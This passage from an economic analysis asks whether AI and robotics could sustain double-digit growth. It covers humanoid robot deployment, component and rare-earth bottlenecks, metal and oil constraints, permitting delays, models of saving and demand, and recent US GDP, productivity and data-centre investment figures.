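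Factories have used robots for decades, mostly arms bolted to the floor that repeat one movement. Humanoids, which are shaped roughly like people, could in principle take over a workstation without anybody redesigning it. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, a Figure AI humanoid moves parts from containers into trolleys and hauls the trolleys away. A BMW logistics executive told The New York Times that these robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). This is better evidence than most because it comes from the robot's customer rather than its maker.

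Other factories give humanoids similarly narrow jobs. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) describes them working at a nut-fitting station and sorting console covers at Xiaomi's car plant in China. Volvo's plant in Ghent has only begun to train them, according to Leggett's *Volvo Cars trains Hexagon Robotics’ humanoids for manufacturing* (2026). Chinese clothing manufacturers are trying out robots that load fabric into sewing machines. The head of the company that makes those robots says in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) that they handle single steps well but can't run a whole production process without people.

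Nearly all published success rates for robots come from their makers, who choose the task and the conditions, so the rates are weak evidence of how a robot would perform over an ordinary shift. Reliability matters because a robot that often needs help saves little labour. If a task takes 20 seconds and the robot fails once in 100 attempts, somebody has to step in about every half hour, and one person could look after several robots. If it fails once in ten attempts, somebody has to step in about every three minutes and might as well do the job.

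Tesla has started early production of its Optimus humanoid but doesn't expect to deliver any to other companies until around the end of 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the AI, the hands and the robot's durability all need more work. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company has to make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. The fingers are especially difficult because they must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but survive constant use. Tesla also lacks training data, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks.

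Ben Armstrong, who studies manufacturing at MIT, doubts that factories need humanoids, because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs far more cheaply. General Motors is testing robots that have arms and hands but no legs. Armstrong's point is a good argument against some of the humanoid makers' sales forecasts, but it matters less for economic growth, which depends on how much work machines can do, whatever their shape.

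Construction is less automated than manufacturing. Each robot on a building site does one job, such as tying reinforcing bars, drilling ceilings or marking out floor plans, and people do most of the rest. A site changes every day, so a robot can't rely on finding things where they were yesterday. Mines are easier to automate, and driverless trucks have hauled ore in Australia for more than a decade.

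### How many robots the world makes

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments differ by a factor of two. For the first half of 2026, one research firm counted 19,100 worldwide and another more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for China alone, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Another Chinese industry body put China's figure above 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, Global Times, 2026). These groups probably define humanoids differently.

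The estimates all show that humanoid robot output is growing very fast and that most of it is Chinese. China's share was 77.9 percent according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and 97 percent by the highest Chinese count. The largest maker, AgiBot, says it shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026 and had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Epoch AI's estimate of 16,000 for 2025.

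But few of these robots produce much. Counterpoint attributes most of the third quarter's growth to robots that serve people in amusement parks, shops and other public places. The sales figures therefore show that manufacturers can expand quickly, but not that robots are replacing many workers.

Industrial robots do far more of the world's work. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a summary of the International Federation of Robotics' yearly survey, gives the numbers that factories installed in 2025:

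| | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| World | over 600,000 | +11% |

These figures count robots by where they were installed. Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, and foreign makers supplied the rest. The number of robots at work has more than doubled in seven years, growing just over 10 percent a year. World output grew much more slowly because there is still only about one industrial robot for every 700 workers. IFR expects installations to grow by about 7 percent a year from 2026, reaching 806,000 in 2029, so the industry is not planning for anything like an industrial explosion.

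### How fast robot production could grow

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Epoch AI researchers Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if, at the end of 2027, robots became able to do most manual work and money were then no obstacle. They assume that people still run the factories and that the robots don't yet help to build more robots. They conclude that a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck.

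Denain and Rivière reach this estimate in two ways. First, they look at how production grew when wars suddenly raised demand. American output of fighter planes, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and then 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, this yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to robots, output of established types such as arms and drones would double every 10 to 16 months, and output of four-legged robots every 5 to 8 months. For humanoids, the method gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. They trust this result less, because humanoid production has been doubling every six months from almost nothing.

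They also work out how many humanoids the world's present supply of each part would allow, if robot makers bought all of it:

| Part | What it does | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | Gears for heavily loaded joints | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | Compact gears for wrists and fingers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise encoders | Measure force and position | 1.25 million |
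| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a push or pull | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4.5 million |

Reducers are the first bottleneck because each main joint needs these gears to turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. Bearings, batteries and cameras are not an obstacle because factories already make them by the billion. *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consultancy McKinsey, describes the same problem for companies buying robot parts. It finds that actuators, the units that move the joints, are the most expensive part of a humanoid and have one of the least developed supplier networks.

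Reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they only need to be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre and their makers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But this assumes the robots have fairly simple hands. Tesla's design has about 50 actuators in each hand. If other makers copied it, a robot might need three times as many reducers, and the same supply would be enough for only 1.7 to 5 million robots a year. Makers could avoid this by using simple grippers, which are good enough for much factory and warehouse work.

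Assembling the robots is less of a problem. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the plants and at most 120,000 to run them. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American carmaker can convert an existing plant in six to ten months.

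These rates are close to what Binder's model of an automated economy requires. In the model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. If production reached 7.5 million a year at the end of 2030 and kept doubling annually, the world would have roughly 17 million humanoids by the end of 2031. At the low end of Denain and Rivière's estimate, the world would have about 6 million, and the boom would start a year or two later than in the model.

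Even the higher figure would change world output very little at first. A humanoid that worked as fast as a person and almost without a break could replace about four people. Ten million of them a year would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, or just over 1 percent of the world's workforce. Production would have to double three more times before new humanoids added the equivalent of 9 percent of the workforce each year. If the breakthrough came at the end of 2027 and humanoid production then doubled every year, humanoids could support double-digit world growth from about 2034. A country that got most of the robots could reach that rate sooner, since 40 million workers is a quarter of the American workforce.

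### Magnets and dependence on China

Most robot motors use strong permanent magnets that contain rare-earth metals. An electric car's motors contain one or two kilograms of these magnets. If a humanoid robot needed three kilograms, making 10 million a year would use about as much magnet material as all the electric cars sold in 2025. Suppliers could probably meet that demand within a few years, but making hundreds of millions of robots a year would require several times the world's current magnet production.

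Known reserves of rare earths are more than 90 million tonnes, over 200 times what miners extract in a year. Binder identifies dysprosium as the hardest to get. It keeps magnets strong when they are hot, and most of it comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so miners would have to dig up and process 50 to 100 tonnes of other rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, which would be expensive but possible. Motors without rare earths also exist, but they are heavier because common ferrite magnets store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets.

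Export restrictions could cut off supply much faster than a shortage of ore. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025 it began to require licences to export several of them, including dysprosium. Chinese companies are also expanding reducer production fastest. Denain and Rivière note that suppliers, robot makers and customers are clustered in the same Chinese industrial regions, so they can improve designs faster than the scattered Japanese firms that used to lead. Other countries could build their own refineries and gear factories, but that would take years.

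A robot boom would depend on both the United States and China, which restrict exports to each other. The United States and its allies control the most advanced chips, while China controls magnets and much of the supply of robot parts. Either side could slow the other's boom for several years, but would probably slow its own somewhat too.

### Metals

The robots themselves would use relatively little metal. Suppose that after 25 years of 10 percent growth, machines do 10.8 times as much work as people do today, half of it physical, and that each robot replaces four workers and lasts ten years. Factories would then have to make about 750 million robots a year. At 60 kilograms per robot, a year's output would weigh 45 million tonnes, a third of the weight of the cars and trucks the world now makes each year. Much more metal would go into the buildings, machines and power lines the robots built.

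Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer ores. Halving the share of metal in the ore means digging and crushing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings of the economy, copper, nickel, lead and zinc would come to need two to three times as much mining equipment per tonne, and iron about 1.5 times as much. These increases would lower the growth rate of his automated economy only from 0.79 to about 0.77. The effect is small because mining is just 4 percent of the supply chain for investment goods, and because a fast-growing economy consists largely of steel, for which ore is abundant.

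This is a reasonable estimate of what extraction would cost, but it doesn't include the time needed to open mines. For the stock of copper to grow by 10 percent a year, for example, mines would have to produce 80 million tonnes in the first year, three and a half times their present output. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. Mines now add 23 million tonnes a year, or 2.9 percent of that stock, which is close to the growth rate of the world economy.

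New mines couldn't do that quickly, since opening one takes about 15 years, according to a timetable cited by a critic of Davidson and Hadshar. But miners wouldn't have to wait for new discoveries. The US Geological Survey counts 980 million tonnes of copper that companies could profitably mine today. Known deposits of all kinds hold about 2.1 billion tonnes, enough for 13 years of 10 percent growth in the copper stock. If studies of enough of these deposits were ready, new mines would need only four or five years for permits and construction. Exploration would limit the copper supply only if it still took a decade when the known deposits ran low.

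In those first years, industry would have to use less copper. Aluminium can replace it in most wiring, and an aluminium cable that carries the same current weighs half as much. If aluminium made up the whole copper shortfall of 57 million tonnes, smelters would have to produce 28 million tonnes more a year, about 40 percent above their present output. The extra output would use around 430 TWh of electricity a year, or 1.4 percent of the world's supply. The switch would require new smelters, redesigned products, and larger motors and transformers, but it would not stop growth.

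Over a generation, other materials would have to replace some copper. If copper use rose in line with output, the world would need another 7.8 billion tonnes after 25 years of 10 percent growth. Geologists think ordinary deposits, including undiscovered ones, hold 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Below about 0.1 percent copper, the atoms sit inside the crystals of common rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder's estimates for a tenfold expansion come close to this limit, where he accepts that they become unreliable. The low cost he calculates for metals therefore holds for a few doublings, after which it depends on aluminium replacing copper.

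### Oil

Oil would run short sooner, because people burn most of it instead of keeping it in use. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder calculates how much of this a larger economy would need in three steps:

1. About a quarter of world output has gone into new buildings and equipment, and making them takes 1.5 to 2 times as much energy per dollar as other production. So about a third of all the oil ever used, or 500 billion barrels, went into building today's capital stock.
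2. Doubling that stock by the same methods would take another 500 billion barrels. Transport and other uses during the build-out would raise the total to between 700 and 1,000 billion.
3. A fivefold expansion would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than remains.

An economy growing by 10 percent a year grows fivefold in 17 years. If it used oil as today's economy does, it would therefore use up the remaining supply in its second decade. This estimate is rough because the one-third share is based on averages over many decades, but even if the economy needed only half as much oil as estimated, it would use up most of the remaining supply before it had grown fivefold.

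Oil prices would rise much earlier. The world uses about 100 million barrels a day, and production costs climb steeply above 110 million, when producers have to turn to oil sands and the Arctic. If oil use grew as fast as total energy use would in an economy growing 10 percent a year, it would pass that level in about 15 months. Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16 percent of the recoverable total. Companies can already turn gas or coal into liquid fuel. Still, a generation of double-digit growth would need electric vehicles and machinery from its first decade, in addition to the new power stations.

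### Where the time goes

The record for fast building is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. Tesla signed its agreement with the city in July 2018, broke ground six months later, and began trial production about eight months after that. The plant is good evidence of how fast human builders can work when a government wants the factory.

Tesla took much longer to build the same kind of factory near Berlin. It announced the plant in November 2019 and opened it in March 2022. Opponents worried about forests and water went to court, and a judge briefly stopped the clearing of trees. Tesla built most of the plant on provisional permits, at the risk of having to tear it down, and received final approval only weeks before the opening. The project would have taken even longer if Tesla had needed final approval before starting construction.

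How much of a delay is construction depends mostly on what is being built:

| Project | Before construction | Construction | Construction's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai plant | 6 months | 8 months | more than half |
| Typical new mine | 12 years or more | about 2.5 years | less than a fifth |
| SunZia power line | about 17 years | 2 to 3 years | about an eighth |

If robots made construction instantaneous, the Shanghai plant would have taken less than half as long, but the SunZia power line would still have taken 17 years. Permits and land rights caused most of the power line's wait before construction, whereas exploration and studies take up most of that time for a mine. Timetables like these leave out projects that never got approval, so they understate how much permits and opposition hold back supply.

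AI could probably help most with mineral exploration and engineering studies. It can search old geological surveys for promising sites and compare thousands of mine designs. Cheap robots could drill many test holes at once. Some steps would still take time, such as checking how a deposit's groundwater behaves through a wet and a dry season.

Permits are harder to speed up. AI can draft an environmental assessment in days and help officials read it, but the law often fixes the time for public comment, and wildlife surveys have to follow the seasons. If AI also lets opponents write well-argued objections at almost no cost, officials and courts may receive many more of them. Faster permitting therefore depends on governments changing the rules.

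Developers could overcome some local opposition by paying residents, since delay becomes very expensive when investments pay off quickly. If a factory would earn $5 billion a year, its owner would lose more from a three-month delay than from paying $100,000 to each of 10,000 neighbours. Few developers offer anything like that today. Payments work less well when people object on principle, or when a project crosses land with hundreds of owners, any of whom can hold out.

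Slow approvals, like slow construction, matter most when growth is fastest. If approval takes five years, developers must apply now for the sites the economy will need in five years, when it will be 61 percent larger at 10 percent annual growth, or 32 times as large if output doubles every year. Long approvals therefore rule out Binder's fastest scenarios but not 10 percent growth, as long as authorities approve enough projects. Going from 3 to 10 percent growth would mean approving more than three times as much new capacity each year. The first few years would be the slowest, because nobody would have applied for the extra capacity in advance.

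### Whether companies could build anywhere

Binder argues that robot builders could avoid restrictive regulation by going wherever governments welcome them, because they would need no local workers. This argument is most convincing for products that are cheap to ship, such as robots, machinery and solar panels. A company that can't get a permit for a factory near Berlin can build in another country, and governments already compete for such factories.

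It works less well for mines, which have to be where the ore is, and for power lines, which have to cross the land between the power station and the customer. The best deposits of some metals lie in only a few countries. Indonesia, for example, now produces about 60 percent of the world's nickel. The sea floor could be an alternative, since one area of the Pacific holds more nickel and cobalt than all the reserves on land. But by 2025 the body that regulates mining in international waters had not agreed on rules, and nobody had begun to mine there commercially.

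Empty places also lack suppliers. Shanghai had car-parts makers, a port and a power grid before Tesla arrived, and a desert site would have none of these. Robots could eventually build the missing industries, but at first companies would expand fastest where industry already exists. Permits in such places are usually quick to get in China. In Europe and the United States, neighbours can often challenge projects in court, so much of the new industry could go elsewhere even if those regions owned many of the robots.

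## Whether people would save, invest and buy enough

Even with enough robots, metal and building permits, an economy grows only as fast as people choose to expand it. New factories use steel, power and robot time that could have provided homes, meals or holidays. In the formula g = s/v − d, growth (g) equals the share of output saved (s) divided by the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output (v), minus depreciation (d). If v is $3, each extra percentage point of growth requires saving another 3 percent of output. The economy also needs customers, because businesses build factories only when they expect to sell what the factories make.

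### How much people would choose to save

The standard rule for saving goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published his theory in 1928. A person who puts off spending for a year earns the return on capital, r. But people are impatient, and value next year's consumption less than this year's by a rate ρ. They may also expect to be richer next year, when an extra dollar will matter less to them. The number θ measures this wish to keep consumption smooth. If θ is 1, a person whose consumption has doubled values an extra dollar half as much as before. If θ is 2, it is worth only a quarter as much. People save more until the return only just makes up for impatience and for being richer later:

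r = ρ + θg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, which in the long run is also the growth rate of the economy. Rearranging gives

g = (r − ρ)/θ

Growth equals the return on capital minus the rate of impatience, all divided by θ, which measures how strongly people want to smooth their consumption over time. If impatience is 2 percent a year and θ is 1.5, growth of 2 percent goes with a return of 5 percent.

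In Binder's automated economy, machines do all the work and their owners receive all the income, so the return on capital equals the self-reproduction rate. His lower figure for this rate is 0.59 a year. Applying Ramsey's rule, he gets a growth rate of 0.32, or 38 percent a year instead of 80, so output doubles every 2.2 years instead of every 14 months. Impatience of 10 percent a year and a θ of 1.5 give almost exactly this result. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2, and a survey of more than 200 economists that Binder cites found an average of 1.35.

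| θ | Impatience | Growth rate if capital returns 0.59 | Share of income saved | Return needed for 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.57 | 97% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 0.38 | 64% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.33 | 55% | 24% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.29 | 48% | 21% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25 | 42% | 29% |

(Income here means what remains after replacing worn-out capital.)

Impatience of 10 percent is far more than economists usually assume. Binder argues for considering high values because a fast AI boom could be dangerous, and people who think a catastrophe may soon wipe out their savings have little reason to save. Even so, every growth rate in the table is well above 10 percent a year. People's preferences would matter much more if automation raised the return on capital only to 10 or 15 percent, since with ordinary impatience and a θ of 1.5, growth of 10 percent requires a return of 16 percent. Unlike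 a queue for turbines, this limit on growth would last as long as returns and preferences stayed the same.

### When automation makes saving pay

In *Saving for the Machines*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) models an economy in which growth depends almost entirely on how saving responds to automation. Growth reaches 11.7 percent a year if households choose their saving optimally, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). With the same technology, growth is only 2.2 percent if the saving rate stays at 23 percent, the model's figure for the United States in 2025.

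Saving rises in the model mainly because automation raises capital's share of income, which weakens diminishing returns. If automation raised capital's exponent in the production function from one third to 0.8, doubling the machines would raise output by 74 percent instead of 26 percent, and saving would stay worthwhile for much longer. The real yield on ten-year bonds in the model rises from 5.1 to 13.6 percent when the automation shock arrives. If saving is held fixed, the economy has the same robot designs but builds too few robots.

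At a capital-output ratio of 3, raising growth from 2.2 to 11.7 percent would require saving just over half of output. China saved about that much around 2010, so it is possible, but it is more than twice the American rate. Neither of the model's growth rates is a good forecast, because the higher one assumes that households plan far ahead correctly and the lower one that they ignore returns that have almost tripled.

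Saving could also rise without anybody changing their habits, if automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who save more of it. Suppose workers save 5 percent of their income and owners save 50 percent. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, the economy saves 23 percent. If automation cuts their share to 20 percent, the economy saves 41 percent. At a capital-output ratio of 3, those 18 extra percentage points of saving add six points to growth. Caballero (2026) models this shift in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*. There, AI capital moves income to owners who save a lot, and their saving helps fund more capital. An investment boom that starts with overpriced shares can therefore leave the economy permanently larger, even if the shares later fall.

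The Industrial Revolution is a precedent. According to Avent's *That's rich*, machines were scarce and profits very high, so owners grew rich while wages stagnated. The owners saved much of their profit and invested it in more machines. Capital gradually became less scarce, and wages then began to rise along with productivity.

Fast obsolescence could break this cycle, because owners would have to spend their savings on replacements. Caballero finds that fast obsolescence can rule out the high-investment outcome. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) includes a case in which AI leads households to save more and the capital stock grows, but that case assumes automation makes very little existing capital obsolete. AI chips lose their value within a few years, so obsolescence is a real concern for data centres, though less so for buildings and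 power lines.

Many households have no savings to invest. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, households that live hand to mouth suffer a loss equivalent to two-fifths to two-thirds of their consumption. He estimates that keeping their consumption on its earlier path would temporarily cost up to a fifth of GDP. With a capital-output ratio of 3, taking that money from funds that capital owners would have invested would lower growth by up to almost seven percentage points while the payments lasted. Growth would not fall if the money came out of the owners' consumption instead.

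### Who would buy the output

If income moves from workers to people who save half of it, shops seem likely to lose a lot of sales. Kotlikoff worries in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that people who lose their jobs to software won't be able to buy what it makes. Moll and Imas also count a lack of buyers among the obstacles to double-digit growth.

Imas gives the fullest version of the objection in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* He describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only 10 of each per day. When self-operating nets replace the fishers, they move to the coconut groves and output rises. Harvesting machines then replace them there too, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so output collapses.

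Imas turns this into a model in which demand determines output:

Y = C/(1 − m)

C is spending that doesn't depend on income, and *m* is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. In this example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. At first workers get 60 percent of income and owners get the rest, so *m* is 0.62. With C at 38, output is 100. AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so C rises only to 40. Output falls to 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

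This result depends on C hardly rising. If cheaper goods and new products led people to double C, output would not fall. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and a 28 percent rise in C would be enough to keep output from falling.

The model also treats savings as money that disappears. Owners could instead spend them on new factories, which count in GDP just as shoes do, so Imas adds investment. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment has to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent. Interest rates would have to fall to encourage this, but they can't fall far below zero. If they can't fall enough, weak sales discourage investment and low investment weakens sales further, until output settles at about 37.

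At today's capital-output ratio, growth of 11.7 percent a year would require investing about half of all output, a share that would sound absurd in an economy growing by 2 percent. The objections that people would save too little and that they would save too much partly cancel out, because an economy can't have both problems at the same time. If new machines earned 13.6 percent, owners would easily find uses for their money and interest rates would rise.

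A slump is therefore most likely if AI removes wages without creating enough profitable things to build. That could happen if software replaced office workers within a few years while shortages of chips, power or permits held back new factories. Income would then shift from workers to owners before the owners had enough profitable ways to invest it.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a more favourable order of events. Investment sustains the boom at first, because firms need new equipment to make full use of AI. Workers' consumption rises later, as higher production more than makes up for their smaller share of income. Automation raises inflation in the early years, so a central bank might have to restrain spending during a period when many people feared there would be too little of it.

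Imas himself doubts that GDP would shrink. He expects automation to spread gradually, people to find new things to want, and governments to act before output falls far. But he thinks weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. His preferred remedy is a sovereign wealth fund that would own part of the capital stock and pay the returns to everybody. Alaska already has a sovereign wealth fund, funded by oil.

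A demand slump would probably last years rather than generations, because a government can end it by giving people money to spend. American output took seven years to regain its 1929 level in the Great Depression, the worst slump in the country's history. Weak demand can last longer, as in Japan, where interest rates were near zero for most of the 25 years after 1999, though an ageing population also slowed growth there.

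Automation could cause a lasting economic decline if it reduces saving. *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) models people who save from their wages when young and live on those savings when old. Automation benefits the generation that already owns capital, but the next generation earns less and so saves less, and the capital stock shrinks even as technology improves. In the model, redistribution aimed at the right generations and skill groups can prevent this, while cruder policies, such as forcing companies to make their technology open-source, can make it worse.

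The key difference from Fernández-Villaverde's model is what owners do with their income. Automation can permanently reduce investment if owners spend their capital in retirement, but investment rises if they reinvest most of their income and leave their capital to their heirs, as many very rich families do.

### Rivals that keep investing

Binder argues that competition would keep saving high even if most people preferred to consume. Suppose two countries start equal and could each grow at 80 percent a year, compounded continuously, by reinvesting all their output. If one does so and the other consumes half its output, the first is more than twice as large after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would find that gap hard to ignore. The pressure is much weaker at lower growth rates. If one country grows by 10 percent a year and the other by 5 percent, the first takes 15 years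 to become twice as large as the second.

Governments can also create demand, as the American government did during the Second World War, and weapons count towards GDP. Davidson suggests that countries competing for influence might spend more on weapons as AI made them cheaper. An arms race could therefore keep growth in double digits long after people had all the consumer goods they wanted, but consumers would benefit little from the output.

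Rivalry between companies is a less dependable reason to invest. A firm may build a factory to avoid losing customers to a competitor, but if every firm does so and sales disappoint, they all stop building at once. Competition can bring investment forward by several years, but it doesn't guarantee that the investment will continue.

### Leisure instead of more goods

People might also use AI's gains to work less. One economist who reviewed Davidson's report thinks explosive growth in output has almost no chance of happening, partly for this reason. If productivity rose by 30 percent a year and wages by only 10 percent, pay would still double about every seven years. Somebody who started work at 21 would earn four times as much at 35 and could then retire or work 15 hours a week. If people cut back their work and saving as fast as productivity rose, output would not grow at all.

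History supports a milder version of this. American workers put in roughly 40 percent fewer hours a year than in 1870, but income per head has risen about 17-fold, so they have taken most of the gains as goods and services. Shorter hours also reduce output less as machines take over more of the work. If the working week fell from 40 to 15 hours over 25 years, growth would be 2.6 percentage points lower if labour's exponent were two thirds, but only 0.4 points lower if it were a tenth. Both figures leave out any effect on investment. The loss would be larger if people still did tasks that nothing could replace. With full automation, output could keep growing even if everybody stopped working.

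The same reviewer argues that rich people don't buy more and more of what factories make. Jeff Bezos may be 60,000 times as rich as an economics professor, but he doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators. He is more likely to buy things that take a lot of human work, such as a suit made from hand-spun yarn. If everybody did the same, cost disease would slow growth.

Davidson replies that average world income is only about a sixth of the American average. Raising everyone to the American level would multiply world output about sixfold, which takes 19 years at 10 percent growth but less than seven at 30 percent. The reviewer accepts that this weakens the argument, but points out that explosive growth would soon make everyone rich enough for it to apply. The argument that people's wants would be satisfied is therefore much stronger against decades of explosive growth than against one generation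 of 10 percent growth, provided that people in poor countries receive enough income to buy the goods. Once most of the world lived like rich Americans, a preference for free time and handmade things could slow growth permanently.

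## What growth data, markets, forecasts and bets say so far

The American economy is still growing at roughly its usual pace. Real GDP rose at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent over the quarter, after an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, so the economy grew by just over 2 percent over the year to the third quarter.

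Early figures also change a lot. A month earlier, BEA had put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent, which BEA later raised to 2.2 percent. An extra percentage point of growth from AI in one quarter would be hard to distinguish from these revisions. Some of the third-quarter acceleration had little to do with AI anyway. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which uses the first estimate, attributes most of it to inventories, goods that firms had made but not yet sold.

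Output per hour is a better measure of what AI does for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, 2026). It has since raised its estimate to 2.4 percent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Annual growth in output per hour has averaged 2.2 percent since 1947. If working hours stayed the same, economic growth of 10 percent a year would require output per hour to grow equally fast.

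Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. But the first three years of the period since 2019 came before ChatGPT, so AI can't fully explain the improvement. Corporations outside finance raised their output per hour by 5.0 percent in the past year. This could be an early sign of AI's effect, though one year of data is weak evidence. In manufacturing, where robots would matter most, output per hour fell by 0.1 percent.

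### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Company spending on data centres counts as investment immediately, and later people may use AI to produce more per hour. Only those productivity gains could keep growth at 10 percent for decades, but so far the spending is much easier to see.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and should invest about $755 billion in 2026, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2026 total would equal 2.4 percent of American GDP, compared with about 1.5 percent at the peak of the telecoms boom in the late 1990s. Business investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*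 (Rainey, 2026).

But much of this money goes abroad. If a company spends $1 billion on servers and $800 million of that pays for imports, investment rises by $1 billion but GDP rises by only $200 million, because GDP counts only what the country produces. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

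In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main model to estimate how large the economy would be without the boom. He finds that building data centres has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Adding the rise in share prices, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brings the total to 0.6 percent. The effect is small partly because the economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushes up interest rates and reduces other investment, such as housing. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model.

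Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has a much higher estimate, that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). The five companies' planned spending increase for 2026 equals about 1.2 percent of GDP, so his figure is close to the result of counting that spending without subtracting imports.

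Even a large contribution from construction would not last, because investment adds to growth only while it keeps rising. If the five companies spent $755 billion again in 2027, they would add nothing to that year's growth. Wachter and Wachter expect them to spend about $1,090 billion, 44 percent more than in 2026. But that increase of $335 billion would be smaller than the previous year's $374 billion, so the direct boost to growth would be smaller too. GDP also counts the spending on a data centre the same way whether the centre transforms an industry or is never used. Strong investment is evidence that companies expect AI to be useful, but not that it is useful already.

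Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little. He says the signs are visible "if you squint" but calls them debatable, and a rough calculation suggests this may be because the gain is still small. If AI does 1.4 percent of American work, as Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026, and makes that work 35 percent more productive, as in their modest scenario for 2030, the total gain so far is about 0.5 percent of output. Spread over several years, that would be hard to distinguish from revisions to the data. Korinek and colleagues also find that almost all the difference between their modest and extreme scenarios appears after 2027, so today's figures are compatible with either.

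### What interest rates can show

Bond markets could give an earlier signal, because bond prices depend on what investors expect over decades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore rise before the boom arrives. By Ramsey's rule for saving, with impatience of 2 percent and a θ of 1.5, the real rate would be 5 percent if everybody expected growth of 2 percent a year, and about 16 percent if they expected 10 percent (9.5 percent as a continuous rate).

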